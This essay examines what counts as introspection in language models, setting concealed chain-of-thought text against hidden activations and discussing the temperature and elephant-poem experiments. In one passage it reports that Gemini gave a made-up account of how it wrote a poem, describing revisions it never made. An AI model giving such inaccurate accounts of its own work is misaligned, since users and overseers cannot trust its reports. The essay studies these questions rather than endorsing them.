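# Visible reasoning, concealed reasoning and hidden states in definitions of introspection for language models

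## What a model computes, what it writes and what the user sees

Introspection is a way of learning what one is thinking, feeling or wanting now, or was a moment ago. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce statements that look like the results of introspection. For example, a chatbot that has just done a sum will explain how it did so if someone asks. A model's statement about its own states, processes or behaviour is called a self-report. Researchers disagree about when a self-report counts as introspection.

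Much of the disagreement concerns where a model's report about itself gets its information. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. The network's numerical activity produces that text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses the word "internal" broadly, for processes hidden from the user. Other researchers reserve "introspection" for reports that draw on the numerical activity directly, without relying on any written text.

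To tell these positions apart, we need to know what happens between a question and its answer. For example, a user asks a model for 17 × 24. The model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" in text that the user does not see, and then shows only 408.

### From question to answer, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Models differ in how they split up numbers, but here 340 counts as a single token. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step copies in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms the result. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, are its hidden states. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for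 the next token. One run of this process is called a forward pass.

A sampling step outside the layers then picks the next token. The usual rule for the probabilities is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that after "17 × 20 =" the network gives "340" a score of 12 and "320" a score of 8. At temperature 1 the model is about 55 times as likely to write 340 as 320; at temperature 2, only about 7 times. The layers do the same work in both cases, because the temperature comes in after the last of them.

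The chosen token goes at the end of the text, and the next forward pass begins. The model writes "17", then reads the question plus "17" and writes "×", and so on until it writes a token that means "stop". It receives its own words through the same input as the user's, with marker tokens to show who wrote what.

To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text for every new token, the software keeps a key-value cache. At each layer, the attention step computes a "key" for every token, which later tokens use to find it, and a "value", which they copy. The cache stores both for later forward passes to read. An earlier pass can therefore affect a later one in two ways, through the token it produced and through these stored results. The stored results can carry far more information. A token is one choice out of perhaps 100,000, or about 17 bits, while the stored results for that token run to many thousands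 of numbers.

In the sum, the network produces 340 in the pass at the equals sign. Whatever it works out on the way to 340 can leave traces in the cache, and the passes that write 68, 408, or an explanation two sentences later can read those traces. However, layer 30 of a later pass reads only what the earlier pass had computed by the time it reached layer 30, and the output of the earlier pass's last layer reaches later passes only through the token it led to. If the software deleted the cache and ran the same tokens through the same network, it would get the same keys and values back, apart from rounding, so the cache is not a memory separate from the text.

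A state can affect a later self-report through a text route, which passes through tokens the model has written, or through an internal route, which passes only through hidden states, including stored ones.

### Reasoning in writing, and who gets to read it

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute in a single forward pass. It can get round this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them again. The reasoning a model writes out as tokens before or within its answer is called its chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers who use Claude, the model uses this text to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. OpenAI says its own models' chains of thought range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

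The reasoning is ordinary text generated by the model. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) uses gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, as an example. The model writes a marker token that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then a marker that opens a "final" channel, then the answer. A parser sorts the two channels into separate streams. The model keeps its reasoning out of the final channel only because it was trained to. Operators can also manipulate the markers. For example, one program for running DeepSeek's open-weight models switches reasoning off by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning before the model has written any.

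Whoever runs the model decides what happens to the reasoning stream. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not return it raw from the models they hosted. Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw text, OpenAI offers summaries instead, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini. Operators who run gpt-oss make the choice themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them to show users a summary at most, because the raw text may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's instructions.

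| Where the model runs | Reasoning shown by default | Shown on request | Reasoning from earlier turns of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | None on most recent models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary | Stays in context on recent models; the API strips it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older ones |
| OpenAI API | None | A summary, where the model supports it | Stays in context by default on GPT-5.6 models, but not on models released before them |
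| Gemini API | None | A summary | Carried forward in encrypted form |
| gpt-oss on an operator's own machine | The operator decides | The operator can read all of it | The operator should drop it once the model has given a final answer |

Some commercial models have displayed their full reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its whole chain of thought, and summaries replaced it in the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

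A separate model summarises Claude's reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. OpenAI also describes a separate summariser model in both its API and ChatGPT, which blocks harmful content as well. A user who opens the "thinking" panel is therefore reading one model's account of another model's text, not a self-report. The account may still be detailed. Anthropic's sample summary for a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 sets out each division in turn. A summary of the reasoning about 17 × 24 might keep both products or shorten them to "multiplied in parts".

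The last column of the table matters when the user sees 408 and asks in the next message how the model got it. On a recent Claude model, the concealed line is still in the context, and the model can read it. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the API has removed the line, and the keys and values computed from it are gone too, so the model has only the original question, the number 408 and the request for an explanation. It may well write that it split 24 into 20 and 4, since people usually do such sums that way, and it may happen to be right. But it would write the same thing if the deleted text had been 17 × 25 = 425, minus 17. A correct self-report is therefore poor evidence that the model had access to what it describes, unless we also know what was in its context.

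A missing self-report can mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests meant to elicit their reasoning in the answer. Such a refusal reflects a policy, so it does not show what the model could have reported.

### Two boundaries that "hidden" runs together

People say of both the concealed line and the activations that they are hidden, but different things hide them.

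One boundary lies between the visible output, the tokens that the user sees, and concealed reasoning text, which the model writes and reads but the user does not see. The interface sets this boundary, and a developer can move it without changing the network. On Claude, a reasoning block costs the same and goes back to the model in the same form whether the user receives a summary or an empty field. With gpt-oss, an operator can see a line of arithmetic that is concealed from the operator's customers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around a model its harness, and counts prompt construction, answer processing and state management among its jobs. Code of this sort sets the boundary between shown and concealed text.

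The other boundary, between written tokens and hidden states, comes from the model's architecture. No display setting could reveal how a forward pass arrived at 340, because there is no text to display. Someone who runs an open-weight model can record every activation in that pass, but the result is a very large table of numbers that takes research to interpret, whereas a person could simply read the concealed line if it were shown.

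Developers' use of the word "internal" can blur these distinctions. OpenAI writes of "internal reasoning tokens" and Google of a model that "reasons internally", but both phrases cover text that the model writes out. Google also describes the encrypted item that carries reasoning from turn to turn as a representation of the model's "internal reasoning state". This phrase doesn't make clear which side of the second boundary the item's contents come from.

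Text that is hard to read can easily be mistaken for evidence that a model is reasoning in its hidden states. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, observed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writing compact symbolic notes for the rules and plans of a game, which are hard for an outsider to follow. Bold Data's *GPT-6 Astra*, a web commentary, argues that these observations do not establish that the reasoning has moved out of text and into hidden states, because shorthand is still text. The commentary gives no inside knowledge of the model, but this argument does not require any.

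### What there is to report about 17 × 24

With both boundaries in place, a question such as "how did you get that?" turns out to have several possible objects.

The shown answer is the easiest to check. The model can report that it answered 408, and the user can check this against the answer on the screen.

The concealed steps are also tokens. As long as they remain in the context, the model can report "I multiplied 17 by 20 and by 4, then added" by reading what it wrote. The developer can check this report against the concealed text, but the user cannot. The report contains two claims that are easy to confuse: that the text contained those steps, and that the steps produced the answer. The second could be false even if the first is true, because the network might have reached 408 by some other means and written steps that played no part in it. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for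 the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer.

The forward pass that produced 340 could have computed it in several ways. The network may have stored 17 × 20 as a fact in training, doubled 17 and shifted the result by one place, or combined a rough estimate of the size with a separate calculation of the digits. The line "17 × 20 = 340" is compatible with all of these, so the model can't determine from it which one took place. If the model reports "I doubled 17 and added a zero", either an internal route connects the report with the states at the equals sign, or the report is a guess based on what the model has learned about how such sums are usually done, and the wording would be the same in both cases.

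### Three parts a chain of thought can play

The chain of thought plays different roles in different arguments about introspection, and people can misunderstand each other when they don't say which role they mean.

Concealed reasoning can be the subject of a model's report. When the model tells the user that it first multiplied 17 by 20, it is reporting on a line of its concealed reasoning, and the report is accurate if it matches that line.

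A model can also use concealed text to reach a judgement about itself. Suppose the user asks instead how likely the model is to get 170 × 24 right. Before answering, the model might write in concealed text: "the last product came out in two easy steps, this one only adds a zero, so very likely". Comșa and Shanahan list forms that human self-knowledge might take on accounts that don't assume any special inner access. These include after-the-fact rationalisation of one's own conduct, simulation of one's likely actions, and a self-referential inner monologue, which is similar to the model's reasoning here. For a language model, a monologue in concealed text is a text route by definition, and a large part of the dispute is about whether that disqualifies it as introspection.

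Finally, the chain of thought can itself be the report. If the concealed text contains the sentence "I am not sure about this product", that sentence is a self-report, which the developer may read. The line "17 × 20 = 340", taken literally, is a statement about numbers rather than about the model. People who treat the whole chain of thought as the model's testimony about how it reached its answer are reading such lines as self-reports, and they need to justify that reading.

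One passage can serve several purposes. For example, a model may write "I am not sure about this product", use that sentence to decide to check the product, and later tell the user that it had doubts.

### What philosophers require of introspection

The standard used in these disputes comes from the philosophy of mind, where there is less agreement than an outsider might expect. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Introspection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010, substantially revised 2024) lists three conditions that nearly everyone accepts. Introspection produces judgements about mental states or processes, not about the outside world. The judgements are only about one's own mind. They are also about what is going on now or was going on a moment ago, so remembering yesterday's train of thought does not qualify.

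The second condition excludes any process that gives knowledge of other minds in a similar manner, even when someone uses it on himself. Few philosophers would say that a man who learns he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has introspected. A model that reads "17 × 20 = 340" in its own concealed text seems to be in a similar position, since it could read the same line in another model's transcript and learn just as much about that model. Anyone who holds that a model can introspect by reading its own text has to explain how the model differs from the man at the mirror, or else use a looser condition.

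Philosophers disagree about three further conditions for introspection. The first is directness, or immediacy, which means that the judgement should not rest on an inference from evidence about the outside world. The second is detection, which requires that the state exist before the judgement and help to cause it. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone fails this condition by saying in silent inner speech that he is saying a certain phrase in silent inner speech, because he makes the statement true by making it. A model that writes "I am now thinking about 408" may be in the same position. The third is effort, which means that introspection takes some special act of reflection and does not run all the time. Under this condition, not every use of the key-value cache would count as introspection. That is a useful restriction, because every forward pass after the first uses the cache. Most accounts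 of introspection meet at least two of the three conditions.

Alongside immediacy, discussions of language models often mention privileged access. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has it if she is in a better position than anyone else to know her own mental states. Comșa and Shanahan note that many orthodox accounts treat both as hallmarks of introspection, and that many authors doubt both. Some of the doubts come from experiments. Richard Nisbett, Timothy Wilson and their co-workers asked shoppers why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the shoppers seemed unaware that the position of the stockings had influenced them, and denied it when the researchers suggested it. Across several such studies, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outside observers. Nisbett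 and Wilson held that people lack access to the processes behind their attitudes and choices, but can know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty.

That division between a result one can report and a process one cannot resembles the gap between the written 340 and the computation that led to it. The model has access to the concealed steps and the user does not, but only because a developer has withheld the text. Changing one setting on a gpt-oss server would let the user read it too, and the developer could read it all along. The model's advantage over its user is therefore weaker than the privileged access that philosophers have argued about, which was supposed to hold against every outside observer.

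All of this assumes that a language model has mental states to know about, which many people would deny. Comșa and Shanahan avoid this assumption by writing about "internal states" instead, and the main question then becomes what counts as "internal".

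## Treating concealed reasoning text as internal

A model may work something out in text the user never sees, then make a statement about itself. To the user, this looks much like a person thinking silently before answering a question about her own mind. Comșa and Shanahan defend a view on which some such cases count as introspection.

### The "lightweight" definition

They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call the definition "lightweight" because it does not require immediacy. A report can meet one condition without the other. A model that has lost its concealed reasoning about 17 × 24 may still guess the steps correctly, but that reasoning did not cause the report. A state can also influence a report that describes it wrongly.

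In a footnote, they use "internal" broadly to mean whatever happens hidden from the user. They grant that the line between internal and external is blurry even for humans, and cite Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook someone relies on can be part of that person's mind. By this usage, both concealed reasoning text and activations are internal.

In philosophy, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) offer a similar definition in *What forms could introspective systems take?* They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behavior. For example, a man notices that he is itching to start an argument and leaves the room. They deliberately don't require that the process apply only to one's own mind or that it be free of inference. Their definition therefore includes theories on which people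 know their own minds through theory of mind, the assumptions we use to work out what others think and want. According to these theories, a woman finds out that she is angry in much the same way as she finds out that her sister is.

Kammerer and Frankish imagine creatures that cannot detect their own emotions directly. A mechanism in them monitors their raised voices, their rapid gestures and the frightened faces around them, and makes them see the color red when these signs indicate anger. This would be an indirect form of introspection, because the information passes through the outside world before returning to the creature. A model that learns about itself by reading its own words is in a similar position, so the indirect route alone would not rule out introspection.

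Kammerer and Frankish say that a scientist who learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her behavioural data or brain scans is not introspecting, because with current technology she usually could not use the results to control her behaviour at the time. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, finds this baffling, since it makes the limit depend on the state of technology. He would instead require a "distinctive" process, different from the perception and inference we use on other people. This would exclude both theory of mind applied to oneself and a model's reading of its own transcript. The disagreement matters more for language models than for scientists, because whatever a model has just written is available to the next forward pass. Kammerer and Frankish's reason for excluding the scientist therefore does not exclude the model.

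The two permissive definitions also differ. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as a process and allow that it may badly mischaracterise the states it detects, whereas Comșa and Shanahan define it as a kind of report that has to be accurate. Comșa and Shanahan also refer to "internal" rather than "mental" states, so their definition doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

### The elephant poem

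Comșa and Shanahan apply their definition to two sets of conversations held with Google's Gemini models between October and December 2024. In the first, they asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It wrote six lines in rhyming couplets, then described a six-step process from brainstorming to revision. The last step in its description was reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the wording until it felt right.

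The model had no way to read anything aloud before it answered. Its account resembles the many descriptions of writing by human authors in the training data, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was mimicking those. In another sample, in their appendix, the model describes revising the poem by "substituting words like 'massive' for 'grand'", but the poem still has "grand" in its first line and does not contain "massive".

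The paper considers a more charitable reading. The phrase "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics, and the rhymes of the first couplet did help to cause the later ones, because the model read them as it wrote. But this loose match doesn't show that the activations produced the model's account. Mimicry explains the account better, so the causal condition fails.

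Comșa and Shanahan make an exception for the line about revision. They say that talk of minor adjustments might make sense for a model that reasons before it answers, but that Gemini Pro 1.5 was not that type of model. A reasoning model could draft the poem in concealed text, change two words and then show the final version. If it can read the draft and therefore tells the user that it changed two words, the report is accurate and has the right sort of cause. The draft is also hidden from the user, which makes it internal in the footnote's sense. Comșa and Shanahan do not discuss this case, but their definition seems to count the report as introspection.

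A user on an internet forum objected that it was too quick to call Gemini's account of writing the poem a likely fabrication on the ground that language models do nothing of the kind. Interpretability researchers, who study what the activations inside a network do, had traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They found that it plans at least a line ahead. With several candidate words active at once, it settles on one to end the line, for both its meaning and its rhyme, and then works backward to the rest of the line. "Brainstorming" and "structure and rhyme" would be reasonable names for this process.

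This is a fair criticism of one part of the argument. Comșa and Shanahan rely on the idea that the steps describe intentional processes that a language model probably lacks, and the research on Claude makes that harder to assume. But that research concerns a different model, and its findings match Gemini's account less closely than they first appear to. Gemini wrote that it chose an AABB rhyme scheme, which anyone can see from the poem. It did not mention picking the last word of a line before the rest, as the researchers found Claude does.

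Even a perfect match would not show that the model's account was introspective. A model could plan its rhymes but describe its planning by repeating what poets usually say, and it would then give the same description even if it had not planned. To test for introspection, someone would have to change the plan while the model was writing and check whether the description changed too. The forum author guessed that little or no introspection was going on.

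### A model that estimates its own temperature

For their second case, Comșa and Shanahan chose sampling temperature because it has no human counterpart, so the model could not just reproduce a human self-description. The person running the model sets the temperature for each request, so the model cannot have learned the value in training. They used the older Gemini Pro 1.0 because its outputs varied more with temperature, and compared a low setting of 0.5 with a high setting of 1.5.

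When the researchers asked the model to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and in some replies it confused the term with body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model with a temperature parameter. At the low setting, it correctly answered "relatively low", citing its "recent responses". The published exchange contains no earlier responses, so the answer may have been little more than a default guess. At the high setting, it again denied having a temperature.

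The third prompt gave the model something to judge. It had to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect in a short paragraph on whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and end with HIGH or LOW. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted that the sentence was simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it produced this:

> Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents.

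The model then remarked on the unconventional imagery and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan accept both answers as introspective. The temperature influences the style of the sentence, the model reasons about that style, and the reasoning leads to the report.

The appendix has ten more replies at the high temperature setting, of which eight end in HIGH and two in LOW. Comșa and Shanahan picked these examples to show the range of replies, so they do not give an accuracy rate. In one of the mistaken replies, the model wrote that all montane African elephants prefer the "grassland ecobiome", judged its sentence short and simple, and answered LOW. A high temperature makes odd sentences more likely but does not guarantee them, and the model took this fairly plain one as a sign of a low temperature. One would expect this kind of error from a model that was judging its text. On the lightweight definition,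 the report is not introspective because it is false. Kammerer and Frankish could say that the same process took place in the correct replies and in this one, where it went wrong.

Conversations like these are weak evidence about mechanisms. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that behaviour alone can never establish a strong claim of introspection, because a model may be matching patterns in surface cues. For temperature, however, the architecture provides some of the missing evidence. Temperature is applied after the last layer, so it cannot affect any hidden state until a sampled token goes back into the network. If reports vary with temperature, the sampled tokens must be responsible. Comșa and Shanahan have therefore accepted a case of introspection with no internal route to the reported state.

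There is still more than one way for the tokens to be responsible. The temperature also affects the draw of the final word. Suppose a model ignores its sentence altogether and simply leans towards LOW, with a score 2 points above the score for HIGH. If these are the only two options, the probability that it answers HIGH is

$$P(\text{HIGH}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2/T}}$$

which comes to about 2% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 21% at 1.5. Every HIGH at 1.5 would be an accurate report, and the temperature would have helped to cause it, yet the model would have examined nothing. The forum essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the general point that the definition is plausible only if someone spells out the causal process, since deviant ones are easy to think up. Comșa and Shanahan's own description of the chain suggests a repair. They could require the temperature to reach the report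 by way of the text that the model reasons about, which the biased draw does not do.

Does that repaired chain amount to introspection? Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, compares it with asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from the paragraph whether she had been confident or anxious. She might get it right, and her anxiety might have caused the muddle on the page, but she would be interpreting a piece of writing. In Ackerman's *Introspection in LLMs*, someone is asked whether he knows where the dish is. He says that it is in the cupboard, and concludes that he knows only after hearing himself say so. Ackerman does not want to call this person introspective. Comșa and Shanahan open their paper with E. M. Forster's question "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?", so they seem more sympathetic to calling this introspection.

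### Showing the user what was concealed

In the temperature experiment, the model's reflection appeared in its reply. Comșa and Shanahan say it could equally have been an inner monologue hidden from the user, as in models that reason before they answer. They compare this monologue with the inner speech people report when they think about their own feelings and beliefs, and regard the result as a minimal but valid version of introspection for a language model.

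For the run that began with the relentless hordes, the interface could show the user the sentence, the reflection and the verdict, or it could conceal the first two and show only the word HIGH. The model produces the same tokens in both cases, through the same forward passes at the same temperature, and a developer can switch between the two displays after the model has finished writing. So if the report is introspective when the sentence and reflection are concealed, it is also introspective when they are shown.

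Concealment cannot be what makes a report introspective. If it were, a company could give its models introspection by hiding their reasoning text from users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning would have been external because Anthropic returned it in full, and the reasoning of the Claude 4 models would be internal because users got summaries. The temperature case does not fit the footnote very well either, because Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature themselves in each request, so it was not hidden from the users in their experiment.

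Their best reply is that the definition never depended on concealment. It requires accuracy and a causal link, and they accepted the temperature report even though all the reasoning was visible. They also say that hiding the reasoning in the inner monologue would make no difference, which matches the result of the test. On this reading, the footnote only explains how they use a word.

I think this reply works when the model uses the concealed text to find out about something else, such as its temperature, but it works less well for reports about the concealed text itself. When a model says "I multiplied 17 by 20 first" because it can read that line, the report is about the line, so the definition requires the line to be internal. If "internal" means hidden from the user, the report stops qualifying as introspection once somebody shows the user the line. Otherwise, we need another reason to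 count the line as internal to the model, since the network receives it through the same input as the user's messages.

### Which entity does the introspecting

The other reason for treating concealed reasoning text as internal has to depend on what "the model" is. A network in a single forward pass reads the line "17 × 20 = 340" as input, but an agent that lasts for the whole reply wrote that line and then used it, so the line is a step in the agent's own thinking. If the agent is what introspects, its reasoning text is internal whether or not a user can see it.

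Comșa and Shanahan argue for something like this in answering an objection to their method. A model's weights do not change during a conversation. At each turn it receives the history as text, and any other model could receive the same history and continue the conversation. A report about an earlier turn may therefore involve more than one entity, and they concede that it may not be valid introspection. For this reason they had the model write its sentence and its report within one response. The model still generates that response token by token, but they regard this as the basic way the system works, and the system's purpose is to produce a whole reply that reads as the work of one speaker, the conversational agent. They therefore treat each response as one operation of one entity.

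Oddly, the status of the model's explanation of the sum then depends on when the user asks for it. The explanation can qualify if the user requests it in the same message as 17 × 24. If the user instead asks in the next message how the model got 408, the report refers back to an earlier turn and falls under their doubt, even if the model still has the concealed line in its context and reads it in the same way.

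The argument's choice of boundary is also weak, because if another model can take over between turns, it can also take over in the middle of one. Suppose the software stops Gemini after the sentence about the relentless hordes and gives the unfinished reply to a second model running at 0.5. The second model may well remark on the unconventional imagery and answer HIGH. The reply would look like one response from one agent, but the answer would be true of Gemini and false of the second model, which gave it. If the second model had also been running at 1.5, its answer would have been right by luck, since its own temperature had no influence on the sentence it judged.

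Even without such handovers, a model reads its own words through the same channel as everyone else's. This weakens the possible defence that handovers are rare and that strange cases can upset human self-knowledge too. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined someone whose brain receives signals from another person's body and who is therefore wrong about whose limbs are moving. But the signals from a person's limbs normally come from her own body.

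Zakharova bases an objection on this difference. A person can be wrong about whether she is hungry, but when she feels hunger in the usual way, she cannot sensibly wonder whose hunger it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The model in the temperature experiment lacks this immunity because it relies on text that a user or another model could read just as well. Zakharova's question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" would therefore be reasonable in the model's case. She suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than text from other models. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues run their own temperature experiments and reject the lightweight definition in favour of a stricter one.

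Comșa and Shanahan can accept that the model lacks this immunity. They take no stand on how human introspection works, but their definition matches theories on which people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other minds, and those theories do not require the immunity. Zakharova replies that the definition then covers far too much. A smart heating system monitors the temperature in each room, adjusts itself and sends accurate updates to the owner's phone, and nobody thinks it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that room temperatures are not mental states. Comșa and Shanahan cannot give that answer as easily, because they replaced "mental" with "internal", and a sampling temperature does not seem much more like a belief or a feeling than a room temperature does.

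Zakharova also doubts that a lasting subject exists to do the introspecting. She follows the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and that only a record of the text connects the steps. This argument is more convincing for a long conversation than for a single response, because during a single response the software normally keeps the key-value cache as well as the text. How much of the model's earlier activity the cache preserves is a separate question.

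The agent may not be the right owner for the reported state, either. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that networks learn mostly from text by other authors, so they have no particular reason to take "I" in a transcript to refer to themselves. That favours reading "I" as the conversational agent. But if the agent is only a character in the text, it has no sampling temperature, because temperature is a setting of the process that produces the text. The view works better if the agent is the whole system that produces the response, including the network, the sampling step and the text written so far. The temperature is then a state of that system, and the concealed reasoning is part of it.

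If concealed reasoning text counts as internal, the model can introspect by reading what it wrote, but it has no advantage over other readers. A developer who reads the concealed reflection about the relentless hordes can work out from the same words that the sampling temperature was high.

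## Comparing the model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

There is little point in asking a model its temperature if a developer can work it out from the model's output. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection in an AI as a process that yields information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The body of their 2025 paper adds that the third party has no "special knowledge of the situation". The abstract omits that phrase, and Song and colleagues reused the abstract word for word for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

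They illustrate their disagreement with the lightweight definition with the example of a sleeping woman. An experimenter takes her temperature, wakes her and shows her the thermometer, and she correctly says that she has a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused her report, so the case meets both of Comșa and Shanahan's conditions. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Excluding such cases also makes practical sense, because self-reports would be most useful to developers if they could replace outside evaluation, and they can't do that when they are based on evidence an evaluator could use just as well.

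A model need not be perfectly reliable to meet the definition. One that is right 70% of the time would qualify if nobody else could do better than 60% with the same amount of computation. Without a limit on computation, no model would qualify, because someone who recorded every activation and had unlimited computing power could in principle recover anything the model can report. Song and colleagues give an example of introspection in which a model infers its temperature from its internal configuration, while an outsider would need a computationally intensive probe, a tool that reads information out of activations. They count operations rather than money, so an outsider with slow hardware is not at a disadvantage. They concede that a model with a quick way to find the value of a single neuron would meet the definition, but say the definition could easily exclude such low-level states.

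Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could use a hidden monologue to write a sentence and judge it. Song and colleagues reply in a footnote that this would have none of the practical benefits of introspection, because a third party could prompt the model for a sentence and judge it.

### The temperature experiments

Song and colleagues suspected that models in the elephant test were judging how creative their sentence was. In June 2025 they repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the original Gemini models were no longer available. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 replies per model.

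Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a request for a crazy sentence and LOW after a request for a factual one. The subject of the sentence had a smaller effect than the adjective, though three of the four models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. These are mistakes about the text as well as the temperature, because the request for a crazy sentence was still in the model's context and was enough to explain why the sentence was crazy.

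In the second study, Song and colleagues compared models' judgments of their own sentences with other models' judgments of the same sentences. They took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and gave each one to all four models in a fresh conversation, along with the adjective and the subject. Models were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models were, and none did better than chance.

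A tie at chance level is weaker evidence than a tie between two good judges. It does show that these models had no reliable knowledge of their temperature, so they failed the stricter definition. But in the thermometer case, the report fails the stricter definition while meeting the lightweight one. If a model's verdicts are no better than a coin toss, the correct ones may be lucky guesses unrelated to the temperature. Song and colleagues say that the result undermines claims of a causal process from the internal state to the report.

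An outsider with better tools could do more. Someone who runs an open-weight model can pass the finished sentence through the network, record the score of every possible token at each step, and look for the temperature $T$ that makes the sentence most probable. That means maximising

$$\log L(T) = \sum_t \left( \frac{z_{t,x_t}}{T} - \log \sum_j e^{z_{t,j}/T} \right)$$

where $x_t$ is the token that appeared at step $t$ and $z_{t,j}$ is the score of token $j$ at that step. At a low temperature nearly every word is one that the network scored highly, and at a high temperature more of them are long shots. The estimate would be rough for a single sentence and better for a page. It costs about as much computation as writing the text did. If the third party may do this, a model has to beat the estimate before its temperature reports count as introspection. Song and colleagues compared their models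 only with other models that read the sentence.

### Who the third party is

When reasoning text is concealed, it is important to say who the third party is. Suppose a user asks in a single message for 17 × 24 and for the steps. The model writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 in concealed text, shows 408, and reports that it split 24 into 20 and 4. A user who saw only the number could guess the split, and might be right seven times in ten. The model can read the concealed text, so it should nearly always be right.

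A model that reports a line from its concealed reasoning has no advantage over a developer who can see the full reasoning, or over a second model that receives the whole transcript and can find the line with about as much computation. But the line doesn't reveal to anyone the forward-pass computation that produced 340, so a model that could reliably report that computation could have an advantage over the developer too.

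| Observer | What the observer has | Can the model do better on which steps it wrote? | Can the model do better on how the network reached 340? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The answer only | Yes, by reading its own text | Only by an internal route |
| Developer | The answer and the concealed text | No | Only by an internal route |
| A different model | The whole transcript | No | Only by an internal route |
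| A copy of the same model | The same tokens, and so the same hidden states | No | No |

If the third party is the user, a company can once again make its models count as introspective by hiding their reasoning. The footnote suggests that Song and colleagues would reject this, since it allows the third party to prompt the model. But prompting produces new text, which may differ from the hidden reasoning. The third party can still learn the temperature this way, because it stays the same from one run to the next, but may not learn the steps of this particular sum, because on another run the model might calculate 17 × 25 and subtract 17. To exclude reports that merely repeat concealed text, the definition must specify that the third party has access to everything the model wrote. The phrase about "special knowledge" could even have the opposite effect, because a developer who can read the concealed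 log arguably has special knowledge of the situation. Excluding the developer would leave only the user to compare with.

The third party can also have too much information, as the copy in the last row does. A copy with the complete context recomputes the same hidden states, so it can report anything about them as well as the original can. If a definition counts this copy as an outside observer, no language model can introspect under that definition. The outside model therefore has to be a different network, and the result will depend on how different it is.

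Researchers have compared models with different observers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the hypothesis of privileged access by what "external behavioural analysis" cannot reliably recover. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, say that a model has "strict" privileged access to a quantity if it can access the quantity through its internal states and an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. They don't say whether concealed reasoning counts as output, but they ran models without it, so the question did not arise in their experiment.

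That experiment tested control rather than self-report. Four open-weight models repeated the same sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. A probe computed the score from the model's hidden states, for example by measuring how positively they represented the sentence. Because the sentence never changed, nobody could tell from the conversation what the score measured. On a set of film-review sentences, the probe's reading became more positive whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some settings showed statistically significant control, but the effects were small and did not hold across models and datasets.

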